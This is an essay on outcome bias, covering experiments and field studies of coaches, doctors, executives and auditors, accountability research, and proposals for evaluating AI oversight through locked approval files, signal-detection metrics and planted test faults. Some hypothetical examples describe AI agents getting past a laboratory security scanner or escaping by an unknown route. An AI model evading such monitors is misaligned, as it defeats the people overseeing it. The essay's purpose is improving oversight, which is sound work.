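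The experiments cannot settle the argument between Zimmerman and Hartman about whether a careless engineer deserves more blame after an accident. Baron and Hershey asked about the quality of thinking because they accept that punishment might reasonably depend on results. Gino and colleagues measured blame and punishment, and someone who believes in moral luck would say that their participants were right to respond to harm. Nobes and colleagues (2023) note that the effect seems to fit theories in which intuition and emotion drive moral judgement more than principles do. Even if those theories are correct, they explain where the judgement comes from without showing whether it is justified.

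### From short cases to AI oversight

Most of these experiments use a page or less of text, with the odds stated and one person in charge. The drawbridge trial lasted half an hour, which is long for such research but far shorter than an investigation. Real investigators can ask for more documents and question the people involved, but they also have weeks in which knowing about the accident can affect how they interpret everything they read. It is hard to say whether the effect would be larger or smaller under those conditions.

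Short cases also make the outcome more vivid than the information about the decision. Mowen points out that his participants read a vivid account of a flood but had to judge the quality of the decision from a dry statement of probability. A reviewer with detailed logs of who opened which file and for how long would have more concrete evidence about the decision than odds. But many accidents at AI laboratories would also be more vivid than two sentences about a failed operation.

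None of these experiments asked anyone to judge the oversight of an AI system, so their results may not apply to it. Each person in the cases made one identifiable choice, but at an AI lab there may be no single decision to rate. We can't tell from the surgical cases whether judges would then rely even more on the outcome, since it is the only clear fact they have, or be more lenient, because no individual is an obvious target.

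Baron and Hershey's surgical experiments and the replication also lacked a group that rated the decision without learning the result, so it is unclear whether a failure lowers people's ratings, a success raises them, or both. If the effect comes mostly from success raising ratings, the main danger for a laboratory is that reviewers overrate approvals that turned out well by luck, and studying accident investigations will not reveal this.

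An experiment on AI oversight could combine Mowen's design with this missing group. Researchers would write one approval file showing careful testing and another showing changes approved without being read. Each file would have three versions: one that ends with a leak, one that ends without incident, and one that stops at the approval. Each auditor, regulator and laboratory employee would rate one version of one file.

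Researchers could run the same experiment on language models, which laboratories already use to investigate alerts. These models learn from text written by people, so they might have learned to judge decisions by their results. They are also easier to test than people. A person who rates one version of a case remembers it when rating the other, which is why Baron and Hershey had to space their cases apart and why the replication needed hundreds of people. A model without memory of earlier sessions can rate every version as many times as the researcher likes. A laboratory could therefore measure how much an automated investigator's verdicts depend on the outcome before relying on them.

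## Records of real decisions affected by luck

The participants in those experiments judged invented cases and lost nothing if they judged badly. Coaches, doctors and company boards have games, patients and money at stake, and researchers can study records of their decisions. These records are harder to interpret because good decisions usually lead to better results, so a board that rewards success may simply be rewarding skill.

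Researchers compare cases that were nearly identical until chance separated them. A basketball team that wins by one point has played about as well as one that loses by one point. If the two coaches react differently, they are reacting to the result itself.

The researchers also have to check that the decision-maker could learn nothing useful from the result. One test is to compare how narrow winners and narrow losers do in later games. If the winners do no better, a coach had nothing to learn from the narrow win.

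### Coaches after narrow losses

Lars Lefgren, Brennan Platt and Joseph Price, economists at Brigham Young University (BYU), studied more than 20,000 NBA games. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, Price reports that coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. BYU's *"Moral victories" might spare you from losing again* reports a larger gap, with coaches changing the line-up after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses. The two figures may cover different ranges of scores, since Price's compares losing by one point with winning by one point. The economists estimated that hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season.

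The coaches were probably not learning from these results. Teams that won by one point and teams that lost by one point had nearly identical records over the five games before and the five games after.

A second test uses free throws, the unopposed shots a player takes after a foul. The other team's coach has almost no influence over whether they go in. Yet when opponents made 80% instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game. This effect is small, but there would be none if coaches ignored luck. Price and his colleagues found no sign that some teams' opponents regularly missed more than other teams' opponents, as they would if some coaches told players to foul only poor shooters.

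### Counting the result twice

An earlier version of the research, by Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, includes a model of the mistake. A coach has two game plans and doesn't know which is better. The better one produces an average winning margin of h points and the worse one a lower average, l, and in both cases actual margins vary around the average with standard deviation σ. After a game with margin P (negative for a loss), Bayes' rule gives

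odds that the current plan is better = odds beforehand × exp[(h − l)(2P − h − l) ÷ 2σ²]

A one-point win and a one-point loss give almost the same odds, because P barely changes between them. A biased coach then multiplies the odds by an extra factor, k, after a win and divides them by k after a loss. This counts the result twice, since the margin already shows who won.

Suppose the margin leaves even odds that the current plan is better, and k is 1.5. After a narrow win, the coach puts that chance at 60% and keeps the plan. After a narrow loss, the coach puts it at 40% and switches. The estimate should be 50% in both cases, so the coach is overconfident in the plan after a win and too doubtful of it after a loss.

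Lefgren and colleagues tested the model on 5,661 American football games over 25 seasons. They measured a team's strategy by how often it passed the ball instead of running with it. After a game decided by six points or fewer, a team that had passed 10 percentage points more than average passed about 2.5 percentage points more than average in its next game if it had won, but only about 1.5 percentage points more if it had lost.

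Winners of these close games were only 1.8 percentage points more likely to win their next game, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Teams that won by one or two points did have a significant advantage in the next game, which counts against the argument, but the advantage was no longer significant once the economists accounted for how strong the teams were.

Two other tests make learning an even less likely explanation. Losing by the margin bookmakers predicted gives a coach no new reason to doubt the plan, but coaches responded to expected and unexpected results in almost the same way. They also revised their attacking strategy when the defence was responsible for the loss.

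Coaches with strong records seemed less biased. Teams that had won every game in the first half of the season stuck with their strategy about equally after close wins and close losses, while teams that had lost every game abandoned it after another loss. In the model, a confident coach can be just as biased without changing plans, because he still thinks his strategy is more likely right than not. Likewise, an AI laboratory that stays calm after an unlucky accident may be no better at recognising luck than one that panics.

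Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023) reproduced the basketball finding in *Replication* and found similar patterns in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football, although the bias had weakened over time in some cases.

The records can't show what the coaches were thinking. A coach may know that a one-point loss means little and still change the line-up because the owners expect a response. That would be a sensible precaution, since Lefgren and Platt found in separate work that teams fire coaches over results the coaches can't control. An AI laboratory's safety staff could also rewrite a good rule after an accident to satisfy the board, and in that case teaching them about outcome bias would not help much.

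### Shots off the post

In *Fooled by Performance Randomness* (2019), Gauriot and Page studied how people judge someone else, rather than their own strategy as coaches do. They looked at football (soccer) shots that hit the post or crossbar. Of these, 2,387 went in and 10,679 bounced away, according to The Conversation's *Skill vs luck*. Gauriot and Page matched each goal with misses from within 45 centimetres of the same spot and found no visible difference in skill between the players.

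Journalists nevertheless gave the scorers much higher match ratings, and coaches gave them more playing time in the next match. The higher ratings could be justified if journalists were rating what a player contributed to the result, since a lucky goal still counts. The extra playing time is harder to justify because it is a decision about the future. The scorers didn't play better afterwards, so any confidence they gained from scoring doesn't justify it either.

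A lucky goal helped up-and-coming players more than established ones, according to Page's university (UTS, 2019). Coaches should learn more from real evidence about a player they barely know, but how a ball bounces off a post is not evidence of skill.

*Selecting the Best* (Drugov, Meyer and Möller, 2026) shows that favouring whoever performs well early can be an organisation's best way to choose the abler of two people, even when luck affects performance far more than the difference in ability does. But the organisation it considers has only a coarse measure of performance. A manager who can read a reviewer's logs has more information than that, as does a coach who saw the ball hit the post.

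Automated player ratings also reward shots that barely go in. In *Skin Tone Penalties*, Woo-Mora and Kamel (2026) used more than 76,000 shots and ratings that an algorithm calculates from hundreds of match statistics. Narrowly scoring instead of narrowly missing raised a player's rating by about 0.57 standard deviations. The gain was 0.81 for light-skinned players and 0.45 for dark-skinned players, so the credit people get for the same luck may depend on their skin tone.

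### Doctors after a complication

Physicians can overreact to complications in one delivery and harm the next patient. Manasvini Singh (2021) analysed more than 86,000 births attended by 231 physicians at two academic hospitals over 21 years, and summarises the study in The Conversation's *People use mental shortcuts to make difficult decisions*. Physicians were more likely to switch methods for the next patient, from vaginal to caesarean or the reverse, after a delivery with complications than after one without. The increases were only a few per cent, but switching was followed by slightly worse results for mothers and babies, including a higher probability of death.

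The comparison relies on the order of patients, because a mother doesn't choose to arrive after someone else's difficult birth. A complication could still teach a physician something. Li and Colby (2021) say in their commentary on the study, *Physicians' flawed heuristics in the delivery room*, that switching would be rational if the next patient closely resembled the last one. They see no reason to expect this of two women who happen to give birth one after the other. Singh also accounted for similarity between patients, and the effect remained.

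The timing is further evidence that physicians were not learning. Only the most recent delivery had an effect, not those two, three or four patients earlier, and the effect vanished when deliveries were more than 72 hours apart. A physician who had learned something about the risks of caesareans would presumably still act on it a week later.

A temporary problem on the ward, such as a shortage of experienced nurses, might also affect two deliveries in a row. Singh controlled for physicians' fatigue and the number of patients, and the result held across 2,560 versions of the statistical analysis. However, hospital records may not capture every such problem.

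More experienced physicians switched more often. Li and Colby suggest that a physician who is uneasy after a complication may order tests that support changing the method. The next patient's file would then contain medical reasons for the switch, so a reviewer who read only that file could not tell that the previous patient had influenced it. An engineer who tightens a rule after an accident at work could leave an equally convincing file.

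### Executives paid for luck

Companies differ too much for researchers to compare near-identical cases, so Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2001) looked for events that change a company's profits but are outside its chief executive's control. For oil companies, they estimated how much of the change in performance came from the price of oil, then measured how the chief executive's pay responded to that part alone. They made similar calculations using exchange rates and the average performance of each industry. Pay rose as much for a dollar of performance due to luck as for a dollar of performance in general.

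The boards could look up the oil price and subtract its effect, so it can't have taught them much about skill. But a company might have other reasons to pay for luck, such as executives getting better offers elsewhere when the whole industry is doing well. *Should companies reward CEOs for being lucky?* argues that many bonuses are discretionary, and that rewarding luck can be worthwhile if good luck makes it easier for a company to keep its promises about pay.

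Bertrand and Mullainathan therefore compared companies with stronger and weaker governance. Companies where shareholders had more control paid executives less for luck, and each additional large shareholder on the board reduced pay for luck by roughly a quarter to a third. If paying for luck were good for shareholders, these companies should have done it at least as much as the others. The difference suggests that some executives had gained influence over their own pay.

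Later research covering 1997 to 2016 found that pay for luck existed in the first decade and declined in the second, after new rules made companies disclose more about pay. The timing fits the governance explanation but doesn't prove it. Results also depend on how researchers separate luck from skill, and the first step alone involves at least nine choices.

A laboratory's board would be paying for luck if it gave the head of oversight a bonus for a year that passed without incident because the models were weak. The nearest equivalent to a large shareholder is a group of directors who can question the bonus and have no stake in it.

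### Revising oversight only after harm

In Lefgren and colleagues' model, if k is large enough, the coach considers only whether the team won. A laboratory that revises its oversight only after visible harm follows the same rule. Suppose AI agents at two such laboratories get past the same security scanner. One agent finds customer records and leaks them, while the other finds an empty test database. Only the first laboratory will replace the scanner, even though it failed equally in both cases.

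According to BYU's account, Platt advises managers to consider how far someone missed a target as well as whether they missed it. The equivalent in AI oversight is the number of remaining safeguards that could have kept the agent from causing serious damage. If the database was empty by chance, the second laboratory had no safeguards left.

The football tests also suggest two checks before a laboratory changes anything after an accident. It should check whether it has had more accidents than it expected. If managers accepted a 2% risk of a leak in each of 50 releases, they should have expected one leak on average, so a single leak gives them little reason to revise that estimate. They may have been wrong to accept the risk, whether or not a leak followed. The laboratory should also find out which safeguard failed, so that it doesn't replace a good monitor because of a faulty sandbox.

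The comparison with AI is weak in several ways. A researcher would need about 460 narrow losses and as many narrow wins to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one BYU reports, a quarter versus a third. AI incidents are far fewer and involve different models, tools and failures, so it is hard to find two that differed only by luck. Football statisticians record shots that bounce out, but many AI incidents remain undisclosed, especially those that did no damage, and a laboratory may never notice an agent that escaped and found nothing.

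AI incidents also tend to be more informative than one-point losses, especially when an agent escapes by a route that nobody knew about. The field studies support the view that the laboratory should make the same changes to its safeguards whether or not the escape did any damage. They are not evidence against making those changes.

Coaching and AI oversight also differ in how much harm each kind of error does. A coach may lose as much by dropping a good line-up as by keeping a bad one, whereas an unnecessary check on an AI agent may waste a few hours and a missing one could allow a catastrophe. Where that is so, overreacting to an accident is the less harmful mistake, and the greater danger for laboratories is the complacency that coaches showed after narrow wins.

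## Experiments on reducing outcome bias and rewarding good process

Teaching people about probability is not enough to stop them from judging by results, since even students in Baron's class on decision making favoured the lucky card player. Researchers have therefore tried changing what evaluators see and when they see it. They have also tested whether people work differently when they expect others to judge their methods rather than their results.

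### Hiding the outcome

One way to keep evaluators from reacting to a result is to hide it from them. Brownback and Kuhn (2019) tested this remedy with real money in *Understanding Outcome Bias*. One player, the agent, could spend money to improve the chance that another player, the principal, would win a prize. A random draw then decided whether the principal won. The principal could pay to punish the agent. Because the principal knew exactly how much the agent had spent, the draw added no information about the agent's effort.

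Principals who saw the draw before deciding punished agents for bad luck as heavily as for a 1.4 standard deviation drop in effort. When principals had to decide before seeing the draw, this unfair penalty disappeared and their punishments were twice as responsive to effort.

However, few people chose to avoid the information. Nearly 90% of principals looked at the result first when looking was free, and 30% were willing to pay to see it. When agents controlled the information, they were nearly twice as likely to reveal good luck as bad, which reduced their punishments. A laboratory that lets its managers choose which results to mention in a performance review gives them the same opportunity. Laboratories should therefore decide in advance what evaluators will see, with no exceptions for either side.

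Using independent evaluators didn't solve the problem. Third parties with no stake in the draw punished bad luck as much as the principals did. Other third parties estimated how hard an agent had worked over all the rounds, and their estimates were lower if they had seen the agent have bad luck in one. An outside auditor could likewise come to see an unlucky release manager as careless, even with an accurate record of the release.

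Effort in this game was a single number, but an evaluator of AI oversight has to infer it from files and logs. Better records may reduce outcome bias even when the evaluator knows the result. Ferguson (2025) compared coaches' ratings of professional football players after narrow wins and narrow losses, and found more outcome bias in ratings based on less complete performance measures.

### Comparing cases side by side

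Kneer and Machery found that people give less weight to luck when they see the lucky and unlucky cases together. Sezer, Zhang and colleagues expected the same result in *Overcoming the outcome bias* (2016) but found the opposite. Their participants judged a person whose fair intentions led to a bad result, a person whose selfish intentions led to a good one, or both. Those who judged both gave the outcomes more weight. The same happened when third parties allocated funds to investment managers.

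The two findings may be compatible. Kneer and Machery's pairs differed only in luck, so comparing them made the luck obvious. In Sezer's pairs, the intentions differed too, and participants may have found the results easier to compare than the intentions. Managers at a laboratory usually face the second kind of comparison, such as between a careful release that leaked data and a careless one that did not. If they rank staff at an annual meeting with everyone's incident counts on one page, they may make outcome bias worse.

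Francesca Gino was one of Sezer's co-authors on the paper. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report who handled the data in their work with her, Zhang wrote that only she and Sezer had collected and analysed the data for this paper.

### Warnings and alternative outcomes

The simplest remedy is to tell evaluators to ignore the result. In the drawbridge trial, a warning from the judge hardly changed the verdicts. Accounting researchers have studied the same problem in lawsuits against auditors, where jurors know that the auditor approved a company's accounts and missed a fraud. *Debiasing the Outcome Effect* (Clarkson, Emby and Watt, 2002) examines the role of instructions in such a case.

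Kadous (2001), in *Improving Jurors' Evaluations of Auditors in Negligence Cases*, suggests why a simple warning might fail. Jurors feel bad when they learn of the loss, and they may treat that feeling as evidence of how blameworthy the auditor is. If so, telling jurors where the feeling comes from would be more useful than telling them to disregard the loss.

Legal professionals can overcome the bias in at least some conditions. In *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions* (1997), judges rated auditors lower after a bad outcome, but one of the methods tested brought ratings roughly back to those of judges who did not know the outcome.

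Another remedy is to ask people how else things could have turned out. Hal Arkes and colleagues (1988) found that neuropsychologists showed less hindsight bias about a diagnosis if they first gave a reason why each possible diagnosis might be correct. But asking for too many alternatives can increase the bias. Lawrence Sanna and colleagues (2002) found that people who had to list ten ways a historical conflict could have ended differently saw the actual ending as more inevitable, probably because they struggled to think of ten. An accident investigator should perhaps ask for only two or three.

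These experiments concern hindsight bias, so they don't show whether listing alternatives would also reduce outcome bias.

### Recording reasons before the result

People misremember what they expected. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth (1975) asked students to estimate the chances of various events, and later asked them to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had. With a dated record, an evaluator doesn't have to rely on memory and can study the reasons for a decision before learning the result.

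The closest test of that second benefit is Sezer and colleagues' last experiment. Drawing participants' attention to the intentions before revealing the outcomes helped those judging both cases together to overcome the bias.

Recording the reasons for a check can also fail to reduce outcome bias. The supervisors in Joseph Brazel's 2016 study may have marked auditors down for justified checks that found nothing because such checks usually push an audit over budget. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) therefore tested whether recording in the budget file that justified suspicion had caused the overrun would reduce the bias. They reproduced the bias in three studies and failed to reduce it in any of them. A working-paper version of *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* found that supervisors did not reward such checks even when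 the auditor had obtained a superior's approval beforehand.

These results may differ because of timing, since a note in a budget file explains a cost that the supervisor already knows about. The supervisors' motives may also explain the difference. Supervisors in the 2016 study penalised the auditors even when they acknowledged that the suspicion was appropriate, so more evidence of good reasons could not have changed much. A laboratory may have the same problem if its managers agree that pausing a training run was sensible but still resent the lost week.

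### Rewarding caution that finds nothing

The obvious solution is to reward people for justified checks even if they find nothing. The same working paper describes an experiment in which 112 experienced auditors read that they had recently made a justified check that found nothing. Half read that they had received a good evaluation for it, and half a middling one. They then examined a client whose sales were growing while other measures, such as its number of customers, were falling, and decided whether to investigate.

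The reward backfired because auditors saw it as unexpected good luck that was unlikely to happen again, which made them less inclined to take another risk. They recognised that the most serious warning signs contradicted the client's account, but were no more likely to act on them than on minor ones. They were also less willing to tell their manager about them.

Consistent rewards work better. In the published version, Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer report that auditors became more sceptical when a supervisor regularly rewarded justified checks that found nothing. In a survey of 127 audit supervisors, respondents rated such checks higher if they expected their own superiors to do the same, which suggests how the practice might spread through an organisation. According to Shipman (2021), Brazel warned that a workplace without this support essentially trains auditors to avoid looking into possible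 problems.

Giving an engineer a single bonus for pausing a run over a false alarm could therefore make the next pause less likely. To encourage pauses, the reward has to be routine and the alarms have to be reasonably accurate. In related research on auditors who used data-analysis tools, consistent rewards did not increase scepticism when the tools produced more false alarms.

### Expecting to answer for the process

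People under process accountability expect to justify how they reached a decision, while those under outcome accountability answer only for the result. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, review laboratory experiments that mostly favour process accountability. Simonson and Staw (1992) found that process accountability made people less likely to keep investing in a failing course of action, whereas outcome accountability tended to make them more likely to. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that process accountability improved calibration, which is how closely the probabilities people give match how often the events occur.

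Some of this evidence now looks weaker. Two later experiments closely followed Simonson and Staw's procedure and found no effect, even though the second had more participants and put them under greater pressure to justify their decisions. In *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, Schulz-Hardt and Rollwage (2023) also ran two experiments and found that neither kind of accountability affected loss aversion. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022) tested professional regulators and students, with better results. Regulators who expected to explain themselves remembered the information more accurately and did not give undue weight to whatever they had read last.

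Patil and colleagues also doubt that the older experiments apply to real organisations. Participants usually didn't know which methods their evaluators preferred, so they had to think carefully about anything they might need to defend. Employees who know the approved procedure can just follow it, even if it is flawed. In many experiments, people judged on process also expected an interview about their thinking, while those judged on outcomes could expect only a bonus. The interview may have helped by making people feel that the researchers respected their views.

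De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability improved judgement when each piece of evidence added a fixed amount to the answer, but not when the pieces interacted. AI risks often interact. For example, it may be safe to give an agent access to either customer records or the internet, but not both.

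### The forecasting tournament

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest test. For ten months, 1,850 volunteers forecast political and economic events. They were randomly assigned to be judged on accuracy, on process or on both equally, and all received the same training in forecasting. The process score depended partly on habits that had predicted accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and partly on how useful other forecasters found the person's written reasoning.

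Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. If someone gives an event a 75% chance and it occurs, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2.

| Basis of evaluation | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Share of readings of a written comment that led the reader to change a forecast |
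|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Accuracy and process | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The group judged on accuracy made the best forecasts, and its lead over the group judged on process grew during the tournament. In every group, people who reported using the recommended methods were more accurate. The process group had the strongest incentive to use those methods but did worst. Chang and colleagues suggest that forecasters can learn things from outcomes that standard methods leave out, and that people judged on process learn them more slowly.

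The process group, however, wrote more persuasive explanations. Readers who changed a forecast after reading a comment improved it 85% of the time, whichever group had written the comment. An organisation that judges people only on accuracy may therefore lose knowledge, because its members have less reason to explain what they know. The combined system kept most of both advantages.

The tournament doesn't support judging release managers by whether an accident happened. A Brier score measures how good a probability estimate was, but it is informative only over many forecasts. Suppose the true chance of a leak is 2% per release. Over many releases, a manager who always forecasts 2% will average about 0.04, compared with 0.10 for one who always forecasts 20%. But after a single leak, the first manager's score for that release is 1.92 and the second's is 1.28, so the worse forecaster gets the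 better score.

The volunteers could answer up to 137 questions, all with clear answers. An AI laboratory has comparable feedback for judgements its reviewers make many times a week, such as whether an alert is a false alarm, but it will never have enough catastrophes to score forecasts of them in this way.

### Conformity and exploration

Process accountability can protect people who follow the rules even when the rules no longer fit. Chang and colleagues describe a flight-simulator experiment in which pilots became better at improvising when they were accountable for outcomes rather than process. But outcome accountability can encourage people to abandon a good rule. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, treat both sticking too closely to the rules and straying too far from them as mistakes people make in changing conditions.

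The evidence is mixed. In *What I do or how I do it* (2021), process accountability made managers more willing to explore new options, while outcome accountability made them less willing. The effect of process accountability may depend heavily on what counts as good process. If a laboratory scores reviewers on how many checklist boxes they complete, they will probably focus on completing boxes. It could instead give credit to reviewers who find risks that the checklist omits.

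### Legal rules that limit the use of outcomes

Courts usually know how a decision turned out, but some legal rules restrict what they can infer from the outcome. Under the business judgment rule, American courts presume that company directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in what they honestly believed to be the company's interest. Unless a shareholder rebuts that presumption, the court will not hold the directors liable just because the decision lost money.

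A good result does not excuse a careless process. In Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985), the directors of Trans Union had approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting without reading the merger agreement. The price was well above the shares' market value, but the Delaware Supreme Court still found the directors grossly negligent.

The rule is a poor model for AI oversight in one respect, because it requires very little of directors. It lets them make unwise decisions as long as they are properly informed. Shareholders can choose to accept that risk when they buy shares, but people whose data an AI agent might leak often have no such choice.

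Another American rule, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, restricts the use of later repairs as evidence. If a laboratory replaces its security scanner after a leak, injured users cannot use the replacement to prove that the laboratory was negligent. They can use it for some other purposes, such as showing that a better scanner was feasible if the laboratory denies it. Without such a rule, a company might delay a repair to avoid appearing guilty. The laboratory may also have chosen the new scanner because of what it learned from the leak, which doesn't show what it should have known beforehand.

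The collateral source rule, which most American states have in some form, comes closest to hiding the outcome. Brownback and Kuhn explain that it prevents jurors from learning that the victim has already received compensation.

### A two-stage evaluation of a release

A laboratory could combine several of these remedies by having one panel grade a decision without knowing the outcome and a second panel consider what the outcome adds. Suppose a release manager approves an AI agent that answers customers' emails. The approval file, dated and locked that day, contains the test results, an estimated 2% chance of a serious leak in the first month, and a tester's report that the agent once quoted another customer's order. The manager had attributed the error to duplicate records in the test database and repeated the test without them. Three weeks after the release, the agent leaks customer data.

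The first panel sees only the locked file. It considers whether the tests were adequate for the risk, whether the manager took the tester's report seriously, and whether the evidence supported the 2% estimate. It concludes that there is an 80% chance the oversight was sound and records this figure with its reasons.

The second panel receives the first panel's verdict and an account of the leak. It must decide separately what the leak reveals about the agent and about the manager. According to Baron and Hershey, the leak matters for judging the manager only if it reveals something the manager knew that the file does not show.

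Suppose the leak came through a flaw that no reasonable test would have found. The second panel raises its estimate of the risk from similar agents and may recommend withdrawing this one, but it leaves the 80% figure unchanged. Now suppose investigators find a message that was left out of the file. In it, the tester warned the manager before the approval that duplicate records could not explain the problem. The panel should lower the grade and cite the message as its reason.

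The hardest case is when investigators find nothing new but the file may still be incomplete. The panel could then use Bayes' rule. Suppose that, among releases with equally good files, leaks are twice as common after unsound oversight as after sound oversight. A leak would then lower the odds that the oversight was sound from 4:1 (80%) to 2:1 (67%). The panel should not use the ratio for all releases, which might be 5:1, because much of that difference comes from faults the first panel would have seen in the file.

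If the first panel receives only releases that went wrong, it will guess the outcome, so the laboratory should mix in a random sample of uneventful ones. Grading each file in the week of approval, before there is any outcome to hide, would be better still. The second panel should also search for missing messages in some of the uneventful cases, because otherwise it will find faults mainly where it has looked hardest.

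| Part of the evaluation | Nearest evidence | What is extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Grading without the outcome | Brownback and Kuhn found that punishment followed effort more closely | The panel must judge effort from a complicated file |
| Recording reasons in advance | Sezer and colleagues reduced the bias by stressing intentions first, but Brazel and colleagues failed to reduce it with a note in the budget file | A locked file with probability estimates would work better than the note |
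| Judging both process and results | Chang and colleagues found that a combined score preserved most of the accuracy and persuasiveness | The same would hold when serious outcomes are rare |
| Adding the outcome through a second panel | No direct test among these experiments | The second panel would change the grade only for good reasons |

Managers would soon learn what a good file looks like, and some would write one without doing the work. The first panel should therefore check a few files against the system logs, for example to confirm that the manager repeated the test.

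## Measuring oversight without waiting for harm

A locked approval file can show that a release manager tested an AI agent properly, but not how many harmful actions the reviewers who watch the agent afterwards would catch. A laboratory that relies on accidents to find out may wait for years. Hospitals have a similar problem, because many patients recover even if their doctor is careless. Medical researchers therefore developed much of the vocabulary for measuring quality separately from results.

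### Structure, process and outcome

*Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005; first published in 1966) set out the standard division of what an assessor can look at: the setting in which people work (structure), what they do (process) or what happens to the patients (outcome). The same division fits AI oversight.

| | In a hospital | In AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **Structure** | Equipment, staff qualifications, organisation | Number of reviewers on each shift, their training, their authority to halt an agent |
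| **Process** | Taking a history, ordering tests, justifying the treatment | Share of harmful actions that reviewers flag, time they take to investigate an alert |
| **Outcome** | Recovery, disability, death | Data leaks, damaged systems, injured people |

Donabedian's main reservation about outcomes is that they reflect both how much medicine can do and how well the doctors applied it. Likewise, a year without a leak reflects the models' abilities as well as the quality of the oversight. Some outcomes take decades to appear, and a bad one doesn't show which part of the care was deficient. Donabedian still regards outcomes as the final test of the quality of care.

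Structure is the easiest of the three to check, since an auditor can count the reviewers on a night shift in a few minutes. But the link between good facilities and good care is often poorly established. Process measures most directly assess whether people are doing their jobs properly. They require someone to define good work first, though, and Donabedian warns that the resulting estimates are less stable than counts of deaths or recoveries.

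Assessors usually get their information from records, but a doctor who takes poor notes may still give good care. One investigator whom Donabedian discusses separated the faults that poor note-taking could explain from those it could not, and found that hospitals with many faults of one kind tended to have many of the other. Records can also be wrong. In one hospital, the pathologist reported a disorder of the womb lining in 60% to 65% of samples, when the true figure was between 5% and 8%. An AI laboratory that grades its reviewers against the verdicts of an automated monitor needs to check those verdicts first.

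### Hits, misses and false alarms

Much of AI oversight is spotting a few harmful actions among many harmless ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing this work with signal detection theory. The theory separates a reviewer's sensitivity (how well they can tell errors from correct outputs) from their response bias (how readily they report an error given the same evidence). Plain accuracy mixes the two (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science).

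Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 agent actions in a year. In each batch, 10 actions are harmful, meaning they could do serious damage if nobody stops them. The day reviewer flags 58 actions, including 8 of the 10 harmful ones, so the hit rate is 80%. The other 50 flags are false alarms. There are 990 harmless actions, so the false alarm rate is about 5%, but only about 14% of the flags are correct. The night reviewer flags 5 actions, including 3 of the 10 harmful ones.

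| | Day reviewer | Night reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 30% |
| False alarm rate | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 14% | 60% |
| Share of all decisions that are correct | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.48 | 2.35 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.40 | 1.70 |

A manager who looks at the share of correct flags, or of correct decisions, will prefer the night reviewer. But a reviewer who never flagged anything would make the correct decision 99% of the time. The share of correct flags also depends on how rare harmful actions are. If the batch had contained only one harmful action, fewer than 2% of the day reviewer's flags would have been correct, even with the same skill.

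The last two rows use the standard formulas of signal detection theory:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 for a rate of 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −1.64 for 5%. A higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, and a higher c means the reviewer needs more evidence before flagging an action.

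The two reviewers are almost equally sensitive and differ mainly in how reluctant they are to raise an alarm. More training in recognising harmful actions might therefore do little for the night reviewer. It would be better to find out what discourages flags on the night shift, such as a supervisor who complains about false alarms.

Whether the night reviewer is too reluctant depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. The day reviewer had 50 false alarms and 2 misses, while the night reviewer had 2 false alarms and 7 misses. The day reviewer's errors do less total harm if a miss is more than 9.6 times as harmful as a false alarm. That is likely if a false alarm wastes ten minutes and a miss could expose customer records.

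The damage in a particular year may give the opposite impression. Suppose each missed action has a 10% chance of doing damage. The night reviewer, who misses seven, still has a 48% chance of a year without damage. There is a 9% chance that at least one of the day reviewer's two misses does damage while none of the night reviewer's seven does. A manager who judged the reviewers by results would then rate the night reviewer higher.

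In practice, it is hard to establish that there were 10 harmful actions to find, because someone would have to check everything the reviewer had let pass. If an auditor checked a random 100 of the day reviewer's 942 unflagged actions, the sample would have an 80% chance of containing neither of the two misses. Ten harmful actions are also too few to measure a hit rate precisely. The 95% range for the true rate is 44% to 97% after 8 hits in 10 and 7% to 65% after 3 in 10, so these two reviewers might have the same hit rate.

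### Planted faults

Airport security has the same problem to a greater degree, because hardly any bags contain a bomb. People who search for something rare become less inclined to report it, and they get almost no feedback on whether they would notice a real threat. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) examines the usual remedy, in which software adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag during normal work and records whether the security officer reports it. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who catch too few of these planted threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

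Officers at one European airport caught 88% of planted threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the airport's images of these threats and found that about a third looked unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and others lay where no terrorist would put them. When the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray, 65% of the images looked unrealistic, compared with only 8% when it had added the threat to a bag.

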